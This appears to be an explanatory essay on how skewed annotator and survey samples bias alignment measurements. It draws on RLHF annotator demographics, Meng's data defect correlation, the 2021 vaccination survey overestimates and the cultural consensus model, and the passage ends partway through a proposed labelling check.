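# Which alignment measurements survive unrepresentative human samples and which do not

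## Who answers in alignment studies, and what their answers are used for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and within limits that people accept. Much of the field's evidence comes from asking people which of two answers is better, whether a reply is harmful or what good manners require. Researchers also give people the same tests that they give to models. The people who answer rarely represent any country's population. Most are online workers, students, contractors or the researchers' own colleagues. This matters a great deal for some questions and hardly at all for others. For example, twenty students can explain what a common word means, but their politics are a poor guide to the next election.

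In a typical measurement, someone in Britain or the United States logs on to Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for short paid tasks, and opens a page with two chat windows, Model A and Model B. The person picks a topic, and each message goes to both models at once. After at least three exchanges, the person marks A, B or a tie on five counts, including reasoning, style and an overall verdict. The task takes about 15 minutes and pays £9 an hour. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) gathered 119,890 such judgments from 23,404 people for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* and used them to rank 28 models. All three work at Prolific. The ranking reflects what these particular people liked as well as differences between the models.

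### The jobs people do

The best-known job for people in alignment studies is choosing between a model's outputs, because developers train on the choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, the people who label or rank material, compare the outputs. Developers train a second model to predict the annotators' rankings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

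Other studies need people to state facts or norms. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) needed people who could report on American English, so it admitted only US-born people raised with English alone. It dropped 16 of 56 recruits in one experiment and 22 of 62 in another, leaving 40 in each. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used 10,800 labels from three undergraduates at one Californian university to check whether an AI judge marked answers correctly.

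Harm-labelling tasks can look much the same on the screen. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), for example, 677 Prolific workers from 45 countries rated how private various texts were. Some studies also ask people to state their values directly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, before they talked to any model, to rate how important it is that an AI be factual, creative or safe, and to write in their own words how it should behave.

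A skill baseline measures how well humans do on a test for models. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, took its human scores from 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence was plural, generic or singular. Nearly all the people initially available spoke English as a second language, so the researchers also hired native speakers, both linguists and non-linguists.

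Finally, people can be the subjects of an experiment. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) studied how AI advice affects belief. In the study, 98 Prolific workers read a claim, received AI advice in a particular rhetorical style, such as Socratic questioning, and reported how strongly they believed the claim.

### Who the people are

The first well-known feedback studies drew on small pools of people. Kirk and colleagues compared their own pool with those of five earlier studies. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained a helpful and harmless assistant, and Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models to find their faults. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues worked on a dialogue agent.

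| | Bai | Ouyang | Glaese | Ganguli | Stiennon | Kirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave their details | 28 | 19 | 533 | 115 | 21 | 1,500 |
| Women | 46% | 42% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| White | 68% | 32% | 81% | 82% | 43% | 65% |
| Asian | 11% | 58% | 8% | 3% | 29% | 6% |
| Aged 55 or over | 0% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 10% (50 or over) | 20% |
| No university degree | 18% | 11% | 0% | 35% | 14% | 41% |
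| From the United States | 100% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 26% |

The 28 people in the Bai column produced more than 80% of that study's feedback. Only 19 of Ouyang's 40 labellers and 115 of Ganguli's 324 gave their details, so those columns describe only the people who chose to give them. The pools differ from one another as much as they differ from any public: all of Glaese's raters lived in Britain, while the Philippines and Bangladesh each supplied 22% of the labellers in Ouyang's column.

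Less is public about the pools that leading companies use now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues mainly hired experienced US workers from Amazon's task platform Mechanical Turk, choosing the most prolific, and later hired workers from the freelancing site Upwork. In its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers.

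Open datasets have grown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour. Smaller studies still sample narrower groups. Of the 98 people in *It Matters How You Say It*, half were White and 10% were 55 or older. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its 115 raters as a balanced mix of experts and general users, though nearly 65% held a degree and only eight were native speakers of English.

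The best overview comes from the neighbouring field of natural language processing. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Crowdworkers, people who take paid tasks through an online platform, did 46.7% of the tasks in 2018–2021 but only 25.0% in 2022–2025. The share done by other named groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share done by the papers' own authors rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. In the later period, papers gave annotators' ages for 7% of tasks, their gender for 8% and their politics for under 1%, so for most published labels a reader cannot check how skewed the pool was. These figures may overstate how often the field reports such details, because the sample came from a search for papers that mention annotation in the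 title or abstract.

### Probability, quota and convenience samples

The target population is the people a researcher wants a result to describe. A representative sample matches that population on whatever matters for the answer, which is harder than matching it on age and sex.

In a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list that covers the population, so every member has a known chance of selection above zero. A statistician can use those chances to work out how far the estimate is likely to be off, at least if the people selected agree to answer. None of the annotator pools above was drawn this way. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, point out that crowd platforms recruit much as opt-in surveys do, with people signing up and then picking their tasks.

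A quota sample fixes the number of people wanted from each group and takes volunteers until the groups are full. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) did roughly this with an online panel, using about 500 people per task and matching the national population on traits such as age and gender. Kirk and colleagues call the British and American parts of their pool census-representative. Each is a quota sample of about 300 Prolific workers matched on age, ethnicity and gender, and some mismatch with the census remained. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is more careful, calling a subset matched on those three traits "balanced" and keeping "representative" for a separate survey that also matched education and region.

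A convenience sample consists of the people who are easiest to reach, such as the three undergraduates or the visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two models.

Part of the confusion over "representative" comes from machine learning. Eckman and colleagues note that the ideal dataset there often has equal numbers of each type, even types that are rare in the world. Petrova and colleagues recruited groups of similar size so that small groups would yield usable numbers. They then used poststratification to reweight each group to its known share of the population, so that the overall results would also represent the population.

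The 40 English monolinguals fit none of these descriptions well. The researchers chose them for what they knew and did not intend them to represent the US population.

### Insult, offence and the ability to tell

Suppose a Londoner reads a message in which one colleague calls another a muppet. If asked, they might say that the word is a mild insult here but that it doesn't offend them. These answers don't conflict, because the first is about how the word is used in the message and the second is about the reader's own reaction.

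The Londoner answers the first question as an informant, a person who reports on something outside their own opinions. The answer concerns a shared-environment quantity, something that is the same for everyone in a population and that its members can report, such as the meaning of a word or a common rule of conduct. Another competent speaker from the same place should give the same answer. The Londoner answers the second question as a respondent, a person who reports on their own opinion, taste or behaviour, so nobody else's answer can replace theirs. A study that asks many people this question measures an attitude quantity, which is an average or a distribution of what individuals like, believe or object to.

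If the same Londoner reads fifty messages, some containing veiled insults, the number of insults they find is a skill quantity, meaning a result that depends on how able the tested people are. Calling it the human score without saying who was tested would therefore be odd.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put much of this into a statistical model. If one truth holds for everybody, item *j* has a single correct label, μⱼ, and any departure from it is error. If people can legitimately differ, person *i* has a personal truth,

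μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

that is, the common reading of the item plus this person's own stable departure from it. A further term, ρᵢ, stands for lasting differences in how people label, including expertise and carelessness. Other terms cover ambiguous items and passing lapses such as fatigue.

Their invented examples show how easily δ and ρ can be confused, since both can leave one "offensive" and one "not offensive" label in the spreadsheet. In the first example, one annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both readings, the other finds it offensive on neither, and each stands by their answer. This disagreement is δ, a difference in attitude. In the second, the comment is "Whatever you say, boss". Both annotators consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it, so the disagreement is ρ, a difference in skill.

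Chew and colleagues also tried the model on real labels. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs, and two months later had reviewed the labels, including their own. When the model counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the model's units). When it instead counted labels that the annotator later took back, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items). The definition of error therefore affected whether the dataset looked like a shared truth with some hard cases or a set of differing individuals. Four annotators are too few to conclude much about people in general.

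The distinction is also limited because something is shared only within some population. The word "muppet", for example, may puzzle a reader in Ohio. Informants have to belong to the right population and know its ways, which is why the study of American English turned so many people away.

### What annotators are for

A developer may know what an answer describes and still be unsure why a model should follow it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three views of the annotator's role, one of which has two versions. Who should be asked depends on which view the developer takes.

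| Role of the annotators | Whom to ask | A question that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' own judgment | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" |
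| Exercise authority | A random, representative selection of the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If that is the aim, the labellers don't have to resemble the public. Coyne puts Bai and colleagues' study in the evidence category because it let workers decide for themselves how to interpret "helpful" and "harmless".

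To learn what a community thinks, a developer can ask a few people who are good at judging its views, or ask a cross-section of its members for their own views and count the answers. For evidence about harm, Coyne argues that a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions, since the people exposed to a harm are often the ones who foresee it.

When annotators' answers are used as authority, they bind the developer because of who the annotators are, as a small legislature's decisions would. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether the model should decline. One objection is that annotators work for the company, which writes their instructions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations do create bodies with power over themselves,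 as governments do with independent agencies. This seems possible, though ordinary paid annotation looks very little like such a body. On Coyne's view, informants who could perfectly predict the public's decision would still lack the authority to make it.

Instructions often leave the annotators' role unspecified. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such wording explains some of the low agreement often found among annotators, because one may follow company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess at public opinion.

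### The survey researcher's list of errors

Total survey error is survey researchers' list of the ways an estimate can go wrong. Eckman and colleagues apply it to data labelling.

Half of the list concerns who answers. Coverage error arises when the recruitment platform or list leaves out part of the target population, which in labelling means missing annotators. Kirk and colleagues ran into it when they recruited outside Britain and the United States on Prolific, where the other workers were mostly in Europe and North America. They therefore set quotas for 33 countries, but 94% of their Middle Eastern participants were still from Israel. Sampling error depends on which of the reachable people get the work, as when Bai and colleagues picked the workers who produced the most. People then decide whether to take part, which biases the results when their willingness is correlated with the answers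 they would give.

The other half concerns whether the label is correct, whether it captures the concept the researcher had in mind, and whether the annotator biases it, as an interviewer can bias a survey reply. Better sampling does not reduce these errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of survey work on "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no real opinion. Even a perfect probability sample of such people would produce a percentage, though it would not reflect real opinions.

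Most surveys ask everyone the same few questions, but Eckman and colleagues say that labelling projects typically assign about three annotators to each of thousands of items. Three people cannot represent a population, even if the whole pool does. Kirk and colleagues' data has one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts. For specialised tasks, Eckman and colleagues would put expertise ahead of representativeness. They leave open what the target population of a labelling project is. For a chatbot ranking, it could be all adults or only chatbot users, and a pool that represents one group will not represent the other.

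## When a skewed sample gives a wrong number

Once researchers have chosen a target population, they can use simple arithmetic to roughly predict how a skewed pool will affect the result. The error depends on how differently the over- or under-represented groups answer from everyone else. A badly skewed pool can therefore give nearly the right answer, while one that looks like a good match can be far off.

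### Two groups choosing between two models

Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, G and H, and 80% of the people in an annotation pool belong to G. The groups could be graduates and non-graduates, or people under and over 45. A researcher shows everyone answers from models A and B. If 70% of G and 60% of H prefer A, the pool's result is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%.

With the groups in equal parts, the true figure is 65%. The pool's figure is three points too high, but A wins either way. If 60% of G and 40% of H prefer A instead, the country is evenly split, but A gets 56% in the pool, so the same skew makes A appear to win.

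Subtracting the population's average from the pool's gives a general formula:

bias = (share of G in the pool − share of G in the population) × (G's average − H's average).

The gap in shares is 30 points in both cases. The gap between the groups is 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, and multiplying the two gaps gives a bias of 3 points and 6 points respectively. The formula assumes that the members of G and H in the pool are typical of their groups, an assumption that is easy to get wrong.

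A skewed mix of G and H can reverse the result only if most of G prefers one model and most of H prefers the other. For example, if 60% of G and 35% of H prefer A, then A gets 55% in the pool but 47.5% in the population, so A wins in the pool even though most of the population prefers B.

The number of people hired appears nowhere in the formula. Hiring more of them from the same pool leaves the bias where it was and shrinks the margin of error that the researcher would normally report. For the tied models, the figures come out like this:

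| People hired | Expected result for A | Usual 95% margin of error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | ±9.7 points | 41 people |
| 1,000 | 56% | ±3.1 points | 65 people |
| 10,000 | 56% | ±1.0 point | 69 people |
| 100,000 | 56% | ±0.3 points | 69 people |

With 100 people, the reported range still includes the true 50%. With 1,000 it doesn't, and by 100,000 the researcher would be almost certain, wrongly, of a win. The extra 99,000 people are worth about as much as four people chosen at random. More data from a skewed sample can make researchers more confident in a wrong answer, which the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls the big data paradox in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018).

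### Meng's identity

People differ in more ways than two groups can capture. Meng's identity covers all of these differences, and its derivation is only a few lines long.

Let Yᵢ be the answer that person *i* would give. Let Rᵢ be 1 if that person is in the sample and 0 if not, and let f be the share of the population in the sample, which is also the average of R. Multiplying Y by R wipes out everyone outside the sample, so, with averages taken over the whole population,

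sample mean = average(R × Y) / f.

Subtracting the population mean gives

sample mean − population mean = [average(R × Y) − f × average(Y)] / f = covariance(R, Y) / f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest. Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y across the population, and ddc for the correlation between R and Y, the result is

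sample mean − population mean = ddc × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The data defect correlation (ddc) is the correlation, across the target population, between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. It is positive when people with high answers are more likely to be in the sample. The middle term grows as the sample covers less of the population, and σ measures how much people's answers differ.

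The identity holds exactly for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are the true ones. Meng (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, traces the covariance step to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954.

Suppose 1,000 people respond out of a population of 250 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States, and the ddc is 0.0002. Then f is 0.000004, the middle term is about 500, and the error is 0.0002 × 500 × σ, or 0.1σ. On a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5, so the estimate is off by 5 percentage points.

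A random sample of m people typically misses by σ/√m, which equals a tenth of σ when m is 100. The 1,000 people are therefore worth about 100 chosen at random. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and for large populations it is approximately

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ddc².

Here that is 0.000004 / 0.00000004 = 100.

A correlation of 0.0002 is larger than it looks. The sample is such a small part of the population that almost everyone has the same value of R, so R cannot correlate strongly with anything. Even if only people who would say yes took part, the ddc would be just 0.002. At 0.0002, the sample contains 550 people who say yes and 450 who say no. That happens if people who would say yes are about 1.2 times as likely to take part, which is easy to imagine on a site where people choose their own tasks. Random selection keeps the ddc close to zero whatever the question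 is, with a typical size of about 0.00006 in a population of 250 million.

A bigger sample raises f, which would help if the ddc stayed the same. But in the pool with 80% from G, the ddc for the tied models rises from 0.00024 with 1,000 people to 0.0024 with 100,000. This increase cancels the gain from the larger f, because the added recruits are drawn with the same skew.

Election results let researchers check survey estimates. Meng estimated a ddc of about −0.005 for intending to vote for Donald Trump, using a large survey from before the 2016 US election. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of 400.

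Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 Americans. The survey's organisers drew adults from census data and matched each one to the most similar person they could find in the polling company YouGov's pool. For Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as accurate as a random sample of 19 people, and the 85 in Vermont were as accurate as a random sample of 12. No state's sample was equivalent to a random sample of more than 22. These figures come from the matched sample before weighting and include people who didn't vote, but limiting the sample to confirmed voters only reduced the typical error from 13 points to 12. Larger state samples weren't visibly more accurate, although this compares different states, which is weaker evidence than adding people within one state would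 be.

### The vaccination surveys

In the first half of 2021, several surveys asked Americans whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the near-complete record of doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

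| Survey | People per round | How it found them | Overstatement by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Texts and emails to households with contact details on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). In April, its roughly 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. The smallest survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 rounds, while the Census Bureau survey's margin missed it in almost every round. The CDC's count had delays and gaps, but a 5% error in it would only change the 17-point overestimate to between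 14 and 20 points.

Education explains part of the error. Adults with no more than a high school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, which didn't account for education. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. By the Household Pulse's estimates, 39% of them had received a dose in late March, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. But the Household Pulse was weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. So even among people of the same education and race, those who answered seem to have differed from those who didn't. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural living, which the survey didn't adjust for, played a part.

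This should worry anyone who relies on a pool matched on age, sex and ethnicity, like the quota samples common in alignment work. In the two-group formula, such matching removes the difference in group shares, but the graduates in the pool may still differ from graduates in general.

The error in both large surveys also grew from a few points in January to its size in May. This could have happened without the samples getting worse. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), by the Facebook survey's designers, illustrates this with two equal groups, one of which is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The respondents are therefore 80% from one group and 20% from the other, the same split as in the pool that compared models A and B. When 20% of the more vaccinated group and 10% of the other have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and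 the survey gives 18%. When those figures reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though everyone's chance of responding stays the same.

Reinhart and Tibshirani object to using the ddc to grade a survey's quality, because it also depends on how much people's answers differ at the time. The ddc is also hard to compare between countries. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that the Facebook survey's ddc was about half as large in India as in the United States, but the typical error in India was more than twice as large because the sample there covered a far smaller share of the population.

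A more serious objection is that people may not report the truth. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to be vaccinated when only half are, which makes the estimate 50 points too high. The ddc calculated from that error would be large, even though the sampling was not at fault. Misreporting may also explain some of the 17 points, and Bradley and colleagues accept that their ddc mixes sampling error with reporting error. Annotators who misread the instructions would also introduce errors that could be mistaken for sampling error.

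*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found the same problem in Germany as in the American surveys. It compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures. Of these, 29 were off by more than chance would explain, 24 of them too high, and the median error was 9.8 points. In India, Yang and colleagues found an average error of 37 points in a Facebook sample of 25,000 people a week, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of two people. Small, carefully drawn samples can also be wrong. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly selected people was still 14 points too high on average. Only 55% of those contacted took part, and weighting did not make up for the rest.

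### How a measurement survives a skewed sample

A measurement can survive a skewed sample in three ways. The identity multiplies three terms, so the error is zero if either σ or the ddc is zero. A nonzero error can still cancel when a researcher subtracts one average from another.

*People hardly differ.* If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one person is enough. If nearly everyone would, a skewed sample usually causes little error. Suppose 98% of G and 96% of H take "muppet" to be a mild insult. A pool with 80% from G instead of 50% then overstates the figure by a negligible 0.6 points. This is why skewed samples do little harm to estimates of shared-environment quantities, and why a few dozen competent speakers may be enough to establish a fact about American English. A pool drawn entirely from the 2% or 4% who don't know the word would still give the wrong answer.

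*The differences are unrelated to who gets into the sample.* People may disagree sharply about whether a chatbot should use emoji. If old and young, rich and poor, and keen and reluctant survey-takers all divide in the same proportions, a sample of keen young people will still give the right percentage. The ddc depends on the question as well as the sample, so the same sample can be accurate on one question and inaccurate on another. Among the confirmed voters in Chooi's data, the typical error in a state was 12 points for Trump's share and 7 for Kamala Harris's.

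A researcher can't check this from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R equal to 1, which leaves no variation for the answers to correlate with. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, say that identifying the ddc takes outside information or modelling assumptions. Election results and vaccination records provide such information, but there is no official count of how many people would find a given chatbot reply offensive. For most attitudes measured in alignment, a researcher who claims that the skew doesn't matter has to argue it from why people joined the pool and what shapes their answers.

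Meng points out that the ddc is also zero when everyone has the same chance of being in the sample. Random selection gives everyone that equal chance, and reweighting is an attempt to imitate it after the sample has been collected.

*Bias can cancel in a contrast.* If a pool overstates two averages by the same amount, the difference between them is right. The error in the difference is the bias in one average minus the bias in the other, so it shrinks as the biases become more similar. Yang and colleagues tested this on the American Facebook survey by estimating the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate for the vaccination rate, its change from one week to the next, and the gap between women and men.

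| What the survey estimated | Median error | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly level | 13 points | 15 |
| Change from the week before | 0.7 points | 10,113 |
| Level, among people who gave their gender | 18 points | 7 |
| Gap between women and men | −3 points | 1,999 |

The same answers were nearly useless for estimating the overall level, but they estimated differences between groups about as well as a random sample of thousands of people would have. Some of the bias remained in those differences, however. The survey got the direction of the gap between women and men right but put its size at about 5 points when it was about 7.

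True uptake rose by roughly three and a half points a week, and the survey's estimate of that rise was typically off by 0.7 points, or about a fifth, and was usually too high. Over fourteen weeks such errors add up to about 10 points, which is roughly how much the error in the level grew. This largely settles the apparent disagreement between Bradley and colleagues, who say that the survey's trends were biased too, and Reinhart and Tibshirani, who say that it tracked change well. Both are right, because a survey that overstates each week's rise by a fifth will show clearly when vaccination speeds up or slows down, but will drift further from the truth every week.

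Experiments rely on the same cancellation. Random assignment puts the same skew into both arms, so the difference between them holds for the whole population if the treatment changes everyone by about the same amount. There is some evidence that treatment effects often vary little from person to person.

### Wrong levels, right order

A ranking depends only on which items score higher, so it can tolerate more bias than a level can. Two items stay in the right order unless bias raises the lower one's score, relative to the higher one's, by at least the true gap between them.

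The Facebook survey misestimated vaccine uptake in American states in both late March and May 2021, but it ranked the states much better in May. In late March it overstated uptake by 16 percentage points in the average state, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's. This correlation is the share of pairs of states in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about two thirds of pairs were in the right order. By May the errors in uptake were at least as large, but the correlation had risen to 0.78, with about 89% of pairs in the right order.

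The survey used the same method in May as in March, but Reinhart and Tibshirani show that vaccination rates had come to differ more between states. In March, before every adult could get a vaccine, true state rates all lay between about 20% and 40%, so small differences in bias from state to state were enough to change their order. In a simulation, even an unbiased random sample of 20,000 people barely reached a correlation of 0.5 for March. By the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to order the states as well as the Facebook survey did, although the same survey had estimated the national rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

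Much the same applies to a leaderboard of AI models. Suppose the public would give three models scores of 70, 60 and 58, and a skewed pool of raters adds 6 points to each. The order is still right even though every score is wrong. But if the pool especially likes the third model's style and adds 6 points to its score but only 1 to the second model's, the third model moves ahead, 64 to 61. The top model keeps its lead unless the pool favours a rival over it by more than 10 points. A skewed pool is therefore most likely to misplace models that are nearly level. If it does, hiring more people from the same pool will only make the wrong order look more certain.

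## Recovering shared knowledge from a few people

Skewed samples do little harm when everyone would give the same answer, but even people who share a language or a set of rules rarely agree on everything. Some know less than others, some guess and some misread the question. A researcher without an answer key has to work out whether disagreement comes from mistakes about one shared answer or from different views.

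Anthropologists faced this problem long before people labelled data for AI. James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens in the Amazon and asked them to identify each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants better. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder turned this idea into the cultural consensus model, which uses agreement between people to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

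### From agreement to answers

The model assumes that the same answer key applies to every informant. It also assumes that informants answer independently, so their answers resemble each other only because each of them knows part of the key. Finally, it assumes that the questions are equally difficult, so an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer. That chance is the informant's competence, D, which runs from 0 to 1.

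An informant who doesn't know the answer picks at random from the L options, which gives

chance of a correct answer = D + (1 − D)/L.

Someone with a competence of 0.7 should therefore get 76% of five-option questions right, 70% from knowledge and 6% from luck.

Two informants, *i* and *j*, give matching answers if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess the same option. Adding up these chances gives

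chance of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

The formula works whatever the correct answer is, so a researcher can use it without knowing any answers. If M is the share of questions on which the two people matched, then

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1).

Two people who guess at random on yes-or-no questions match half the time, and the correction for guessing adjusts that match rate to zero.

One pair of people gives only the product of two competences, but three people are enough to separate them. Suppose A, B and C each judge whether 200 messages are insulting. A and B match on 140 messages, A and C on 156, and B and C on 135. After the correction, the three products are 0.40, 0.56 and 0.35, so

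D for A = √(0.40 × 0.56 / 0.35) = 0.8.

B's competence is then 0.5 and C's is 0.7. With more people, there are more pairs than competences to estimate, and no set of competences fits every pair exactly. The researcher then uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain a table of agreements. If the assumptions hold, a single factor explains nearly all of the agreement, and each person's loading on it estimates their competence.

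The last step recovers the answers by giving more weight to people with higher competence. On a yes-or-no question, each person's vote has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], the logarithm of the odds that they are right. If A, B and C all call a message insulting, the model puts the probability that it is insulting at over 99%. If A calls it insulting and the other two disagree, the model puts the probability that it is not insulting at only 65%.

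The mix of people in the sample matters much less here than in an opinion poll. For example, careful readers with a competence of 0.8 will be right 90% of the time, and careless readers with a competence of 0.4 will be right 70% of the time. The share of people giving the right answer depends on the mix, but any mix will tend to produce a majority for it. A pool with too many careless readers just needs more people to reach the same confidence.

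### Forty questions and 41 students

Romney and colleagues tested the model on facts they could check. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine, on subjects such as the capital of Hungary and the inventor of the telegraph. The competences the model estimated from the students' agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores, and it recovered 39 of the 40 answers.

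They then picked two strong students and two weak ones and ran the model on those four alone. It recovered 37 answers. It was at least 99% confident on 28 questions and got all 28 right. Its three errors were all on the ten questions where the students had split two against two. The researchers knew the students' abilities when they chose them, so the result illustrates what four people can do but is weak evidence of how four people chosen at random would do.

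The formulas also show how many informants a study needs. The table gives the minimum for a 95% chance of settling any one true-or-false question correctly at a chosen level of confidence.

| Confidence required in each answer | Average competence 0.5 | Average competence 0.6 | Average competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 people | 11 people | 6 people |
| 99% | 23 people | 14 people | 9 people |
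| 99.9% | 29 people | 17 people | 10 people |

For example, people with a competence of 0.7 answer true-or-false questions correctly 85% of the time. If six of nine such people give the same answer, its probability of being correct under the model is more than 99%. At least six of the nine will be right on about 97% of questions. An opinion poll needs far more people because it estimates a percentage, whereas this model only chooses between "true" and "false". Romney and colleagues describe these numbers as a rough guide, which holds only if the three assumptions do.

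### Contagious diseases and hot remedies

The quiz had an official answer key, but an anthropologist asking about local beliefs doesn't have one and may not know whether people share a set of answers. Susan Weller, who helped develop the model, had asked 24 women in a Guatemalan town whether each of 27 diseases was contagious and whether it called for a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that goes back to the ancient theory of bodily humours. Romney and colleagues ran the model on both sets of answers.

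| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Women who answered | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by the first four factors | 69%, 8%, 5%, 3% | 23%, 20%, 10%, 10% |
| Women with negative loadings on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two women's answers | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Diseases on which everyone agreed | 9 | 0 |

On contagion, one factor explained more than eight times as much variance as the next. Everyone agreed that measles, smallpox and whooping cough were contagious and that six other diseases, including arthritis and diabetes, weren't. The women's average competence was 0.82, and the model classified all 27 diseases with more than 99.99% confidence. About ten of these women would have been enough to classify most of the diseases, by the arithmetic above.

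The answers about remedies had no dominant factor. A person with a negative loading tends to give the opposite of the answers that the factor represents, which shouldn't happen if everyone shares the same answer key. A majority vote would still have produced an answer for every disease. For measles, 13 of the 23 women rejected a cold remedy and ten chose one, so a slightly different group could have reversed the result.

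The same kind of people therefore gave a shared-environment quantity on one question but not on the other. An outsider could not have told which was which from the wording of the questions.

The answers about remedies may still have had some order. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) reanalysed Weller's data with a method that allows several answer keys and selects the number that best explains the answers. They found one key for contagion and two for remedies. The two groups of women agreed on the remedy for 13 diseases. For the other 14, one group tended to give hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. Group membership was related to age and number of children, so a sample skewed by age might have made either group's answers look like the local belief.

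Romney and colleagues had also looked for a second culture by rerunning the analysis on the 12 women with positive loadings, but they still found no dominant factor. With only 23 women, it is hard to be sure whether there were two answer keys or none, but both analyses reject a single key.

### A check for alignment labels

A researcher can run the same check before deciding whether a convenient pool of annotators will do. The researcher chooses a set of similar items, such as 50 workplace messages, and asks one question about all of them, such as whether the message would count as an insult in a British office. About 30 people label every item without consulting each other. The researcher then calculates how often each pair of annotators agreed, corrects for guessing and runs the factor analysis.

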